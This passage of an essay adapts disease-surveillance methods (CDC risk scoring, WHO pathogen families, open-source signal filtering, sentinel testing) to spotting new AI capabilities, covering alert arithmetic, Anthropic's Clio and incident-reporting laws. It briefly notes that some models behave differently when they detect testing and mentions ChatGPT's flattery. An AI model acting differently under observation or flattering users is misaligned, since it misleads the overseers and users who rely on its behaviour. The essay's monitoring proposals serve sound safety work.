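| Human infections so far | 4.75 | 0.293 | 1.39 | 0.143 | 0.68 |
| Spread between laboratory animals | 7.00 | 0.193 | 1.35 | 0.034 | 0.24 |
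| Ability to attach to human cells | 3.00 | 0.143 | 0.43 | 0.065 | 0.19 |
| Lack of immunity in people | 9.14 | 0.110 | 1.00 | 0.193 | 1.76 |
| Infections in animals | 7.00 | 0.085 | 0.59 | 0.010 | 0.07 |
| Genetic changes | 6.50 | 0.065 | 0.42 | 0.048 | 0.31 |
| Difference from vaccine strains | 4.71 | 0.048 | 0.23 | 0.085 | 0.40 |
| Global distribution in animals | 6.17 | 0.034 | 0.21 | 0.021 | 0.13 |
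| Severity of disease | 6.71 | 0.021 | 0.14 | 0.293 | 1.97 |
| Resistance to antiviral drugs | 3.40 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.110 | 0.37 |
| **Total** | | | **5.79** | | **6.12** |

CDC classes scores from 4.0 to 7.9 as moderate, so this virus was a moderate risk on both questions. The tool is meant to help officials decide where to spend money on preparations, and CDC stresses that it doesn't predict pandemics.

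A missing test result can distort the total. In April 2013, experts scored H7N9, another bird flu virus, before anyone knew whether it spread between laboratory animals, and they gave that element 1.0. A month later, after the first results came in, its score rose to 7.0. Most of the other scores hardly changed, but Trock and colleagues report that the emergence total rose from 5.2 to 6.2.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose a team had scored the emergence of codebreaking in the summer of 2025, using four elements and the same formula for the weights. The scores here are invented, and with the benefit of hindsight:

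- performance on real designs: weight 0.52, untested
- progress in related skills: weight 0.27, score 8
- ease of checking an answer: weight 0.15, score 9
- number of people trying: weight 0.06, score 5

The total is 4.3 if the untested element counts as 1 and 9.0 if it counts as 10. A team that saw the whole range would know which test to run first, but it might move on to something else if it saw only the 4.3.

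Adding up scores is also a poor method when a danger needs several abilities at once. The Texas virus attached mainly to the kind of receptor found in birds. That probably has to change before the virus can spread easily among people, but high scores on other elements offset this weakness. Similarly, if autonomous replication needs four abilities and a model scores 9, 9, 9 and 1, the average of 7 looks worrying even though the model can't replicate. OpenAI's all-or-nothing criteria have the opposite fault. A team could add up the scores for elements that make a danger more likely, but cap the total according to the weakest ability that the danger requires.

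AI teams should copy the practice of lowering scores when new evidence supports it. A pig flu virus called H3N2v infected 321 people in the United States over two years, but its emergence score dropped from 6.5 to 6.1 and its impact score from 5.4 to 4.5, mainly because researchers found that many adults already had some immunity. Few AI watch lists have a comparable way to lower a capability's priority.

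### A place for Disease X

The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a list of diseases that most urgently need research. In February 2018 it added *Disease X*, a placeholder for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international epidemic. *DISEASE X*, an explainer from the vaccine-funding coalition CEPI, gives COVID-19 as the most recent example.

WHO changed the list more fundamentally in *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), for which more than 200 scientists assessed 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. WHO was worried about the "streetlight effect", in which researchers tend to study the pathogens that already have the most data, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. WHO now recommends some research on every family, however harmless it seems, and more on *prototypes*, which are pathogens chosen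 because studying them should also reveal something about their relatives.

Two outbreaks in 2026 provide a rough test of this approach. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) reports that Bundibugyo virus had caused 1,094 confirmed cases of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 22 June. Andes virus, a hantavirus, caused 13 confirmed or probable cases linked to a cruise ship. Neither virus was among WHO's priority pathogens in 2024, but WHO had rated both their families as high risk.

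That is encouraging, though not very precise, because 11 viral families had the same rating. The rating also didn't ensure a good response. In June, staff shortages, poor logistics and insecurity were still severely limiting the search for Bundibugyo cases. By 20 November, the outbreak notice in WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* also covered Kenya and Nigeria.

An AI team could also group capabilities into families, test one prototype in each family thoroughly, and treat a jump in its score as a reason to test the others. If codebreaking and exploit development had been in one family, Claude Mythos Preview's results on Firefox would have prompted a codebreaking test by April 2026. Viruses in a family resemble each other because they share ancestors, but an AI team would at first have to guess which capabilities belong together. It could check its guesses by seeing which scores have risen together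 in past models.

A placeholder is useful only if somebody funds work on it. CEPI's next five-year plan would cost $3.6 billion, and CEPI has secured $1.1 billion of that. CEPI's *Invest in innovation* allocates 60% of the programme money to vaccines and viral families, 15% to vaccine technologies that can be adapted quickly, and 15% to networks that can be activated in an outbreak. Much of this would be useful against an undiscovered virus.

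Suppose an AI safety team has 30 people and $15 million a year, and reserves a tenth of each for capabilities that nobody has named. That gives it three people and $1.5 million. If employing them costs $900,000, the remaining $600,000 would pay for six investigations as expensive as the attack on HAWK. These three people couldn't write a test for an ability without a name, but they could:

- keep adaptable test environments ready
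- arrange for experts in a dozen fields to be available at short notice
- follow up strange results from users or other teams
- practise getting from a first report to a working test within two weeks

This would be worth much more than the risk rating OpenAI once sketched for "unknown unknowns". Managers will want to borrow the reserve's three people whenever a test of a listed danger runs late, so someone outside the team should have to approve each request.

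### Sifting unverified reports

*Event-based surveillance* means collecting unverified reports, such as news stories, and filtering them for signs of an outbreak. WHO hosts a system for this called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which more than 110 countries use. According to WHO, the version it launched in October 2025 uses AI.

The table shows how WHO's filtering worked in two weeks of 2026. The August figures come from a later issue of WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026).

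| Stage | 15–21 June | 17–23 August |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals screened | 666,000 | 604,275 |
| Signals given a detailed assessment | 36 | 31 |
| Signals escalated for action | 23 | 21 |
| New events verified | 4 | 2 |

In June, about one signal in 18,500 reached a detailed assessment. The verified events may have begun with reports from earlier weeks, so 4 out of 36 isn't a success rate.

South Korea's disease control agency used the system to screen nearly 100,000 news articles from June to October 2023 and found 425 events. According to the EIOS newsletter, the agency found eight of them an average of 20 days before any official notice. Those eight were less than 2% of the events, but 20 days is a long lead in an outbreak.

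Disease surveillance initially missed some infections in the Bundibugyo outbreak. Some districts that first reported cases in June had patients who had fallen ill in early May, so those infections took roughly six weeks to appear in WHO's count. A filter can't find cases that nobody has reported, and districts with few health workers may have nobody to report them.

AI companies have plenty of raw reports, such as the early posts about GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning and ChatGPT's flattery. A team could scan forums, support requests and bug reports for people who say a model did something they thought it couldn't do. Many of these reports would be wrong, since people exaggerate, misread results and promote their own products.

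### How many alerts would be real

As in the example of automated capability discovery, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when real signs are rare. Suppose a team collects 10,000 candidate signs, of which 100 (1%) are real. Its filter catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The filter raises 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are real.

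A second check of the flagged signs can improve this considerably. In the table, this check is also assumed to catch 90% of the real signs. In the second and fourth rows, it lets through 5% of the false alarms.

| Method | Final alerts | Real ones | Share that are real | Real signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| Second check, independent of the first | 106 | 81 | 77% | 19 |
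| Second check that passes half the false alarms | 329 | 81 | 25% | 19 |
| Looser first check, then an independent one | 139 | 89 | 64% | 11 |

The second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a model flags suspicious conversations and a similar model reviews the flags, both may make the same mistakes, as in the third row. It would be better to have a person try to reproduce the behaviour in a controlled test.

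In the last row, the first check catches 99% of the real signs but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The team reviews 1,089 signs instead of 585, but misses 11 real ones instead of 19. If a miss is much worse than an hour of wasted work, the quick first check should be loose and the slower second check strict.

The results also depend heavily on how rare real signs are. If only 0.1% of signs were real, about 2% of the alerts from a single check would be correct. That share would rise to about 24% after an independent second check. Staff who have dismissed fifty alerts in a row are likely to dismiss the next one too, as officials did before Pearl Harbor.

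### Routine samples and Clio

Reports and rankings both depend on someone noticing something first. Sentinel clinics avoid this by regularly testing a sample of their patients, whether or not anyone suspects an unusual disease. According to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026), clinical laboratories in the United States had tested more than 2.7 million specimens for flu in the 2025–26 season by late June, and 11.8% were positive. Public health laboratories identify which types of the virus are circulating.

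In 2024, routine flu surveillance found H5N1 in two people with no known exposure to the virus. One was an adult in Missouri, in hospital with symptoms that weren't typical of a respiratory illness, and the other was a child in California with mild symptoms (Shimabukuro, 2024). A search limited to farm workers would have missed both.

The nearest equivalent for AI is Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

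1. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model gives each group a title and description.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information.
5. Analysts explore the remaining groups on a map, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

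In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a million would cost less than $500, far less than most capability tests. But Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts were part of a coordinated scheme, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also found accounts reselling access to Claude. It used Clio to look for unexpected problems after giving a model control of a computer desktop in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections.

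It also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety filters, which often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful but missed many translations of sexually explicit material.

Pre-release tests could hardly have found these things, because they depend on what large numbers of people do. But none of the published findings shows a dangerous ability that testers had missed. Clio groups conversations by what people want, so it is better at finding new uses than new abilities. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress also describe the users more than the model.

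Clio is also poor at finding rare events. If it discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, a behaviour must occur at least once in every 20,000 conversations to appear in a sample of a million. Anthropic switches off this minimum for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues still warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, which would include one person designing a weapon.

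### Incident databases and reporting duties

Incident reports can capture single cases. The AI Incident Database, for example, is a public collection drawn largely from news coverage, so it can't give much earlier warning than the press does, but it lets researchers count similar cases over time. Researchers can't calculate a rate from these counts, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many conversations took place without one.

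Some laws now require AI companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These requirements are new, and there is little public evidence yet of what regulators have learned from them.

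| Method | What it covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Routine flu testing | Patients whose specimens reach a laboratory | People who never see a doctor |
| Clio | Patterns across many conversations with Claude | Rare cases and what users do afterwards |
| Incident databases | Harms that become public | Private harms and near misses |
| Reporting duties | Incidents that meet a legal definition | Incidents the company doesn't notice, and new abilities that have harmed nobody |

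Flu reporting rules are better designed for early warning. According to CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza*, every human case of H5N1 that doctors identify goes to health officials for investigation. Infection is enough to require a report, whether the patient is a farm worker with sore eyes or someone in intensive care, so officials don't have to wait for serious harm. An AI law could similarly require a company to tell the government when a model first shows a listed ability, even if only in a test.

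### No agreed cases and no shared data

Such a law would need to define what counts as showing an ability, and this is where the comparison with disease is weakest. Health officials agree on what a case of H5N1 is, and a laboratory can usually confirm it. With AI, the result may depend on how somebody runs the test. The same model could show an ability under a high token limit but not under a low one. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

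AI organisations could borrow the practice of grading cases. A *suspected* ability might be one that a user or a filter has flagged. It would become *probable* once the organisation's own testers reproduced it, and *confirmed* once an outside group reproduced it with the same version of the model and a published limit on tokens and attempts. Some disagreements would remain, but two organisations that reported a confirmed ability would mean roughly the same thing.

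AI capabilities also spread differently from diseases. A new virus usually infects a few people before it infects millions, which gives health workers some time to find it. A company can give a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, so monitoring that starts after release has far less warning. But unlike a virus, a model can be withdrawn by the company that runs it, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Open-weight models can't be withdrawn in this way because copies stay in use, and no company holds records of what people do with them.

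AI companies own most of the data, which is the hardest difference from disease surveillance to overcome. According to WHO's *Alert and response*, international rules give WHO a mandate to detect and assess health risks and to share critical information with other countries. No international body appears to have comparable powers over AI. Companies also have reasons to keep usage data to themselves, including protecting users' privacy and not helping competitors. Clio's published results leave out business customers, although an AI agent working inside a company might do more damage than a chatbot.

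Companies could still publish how many conversations they screened and flagged, and how many problems they investigated and confirmed. WHO publishes similar counts every week, with a note that a lack of listed signals doesn't mean nothing happened. Outsiders could use an AI company's figures to judge how thorough its search had been.
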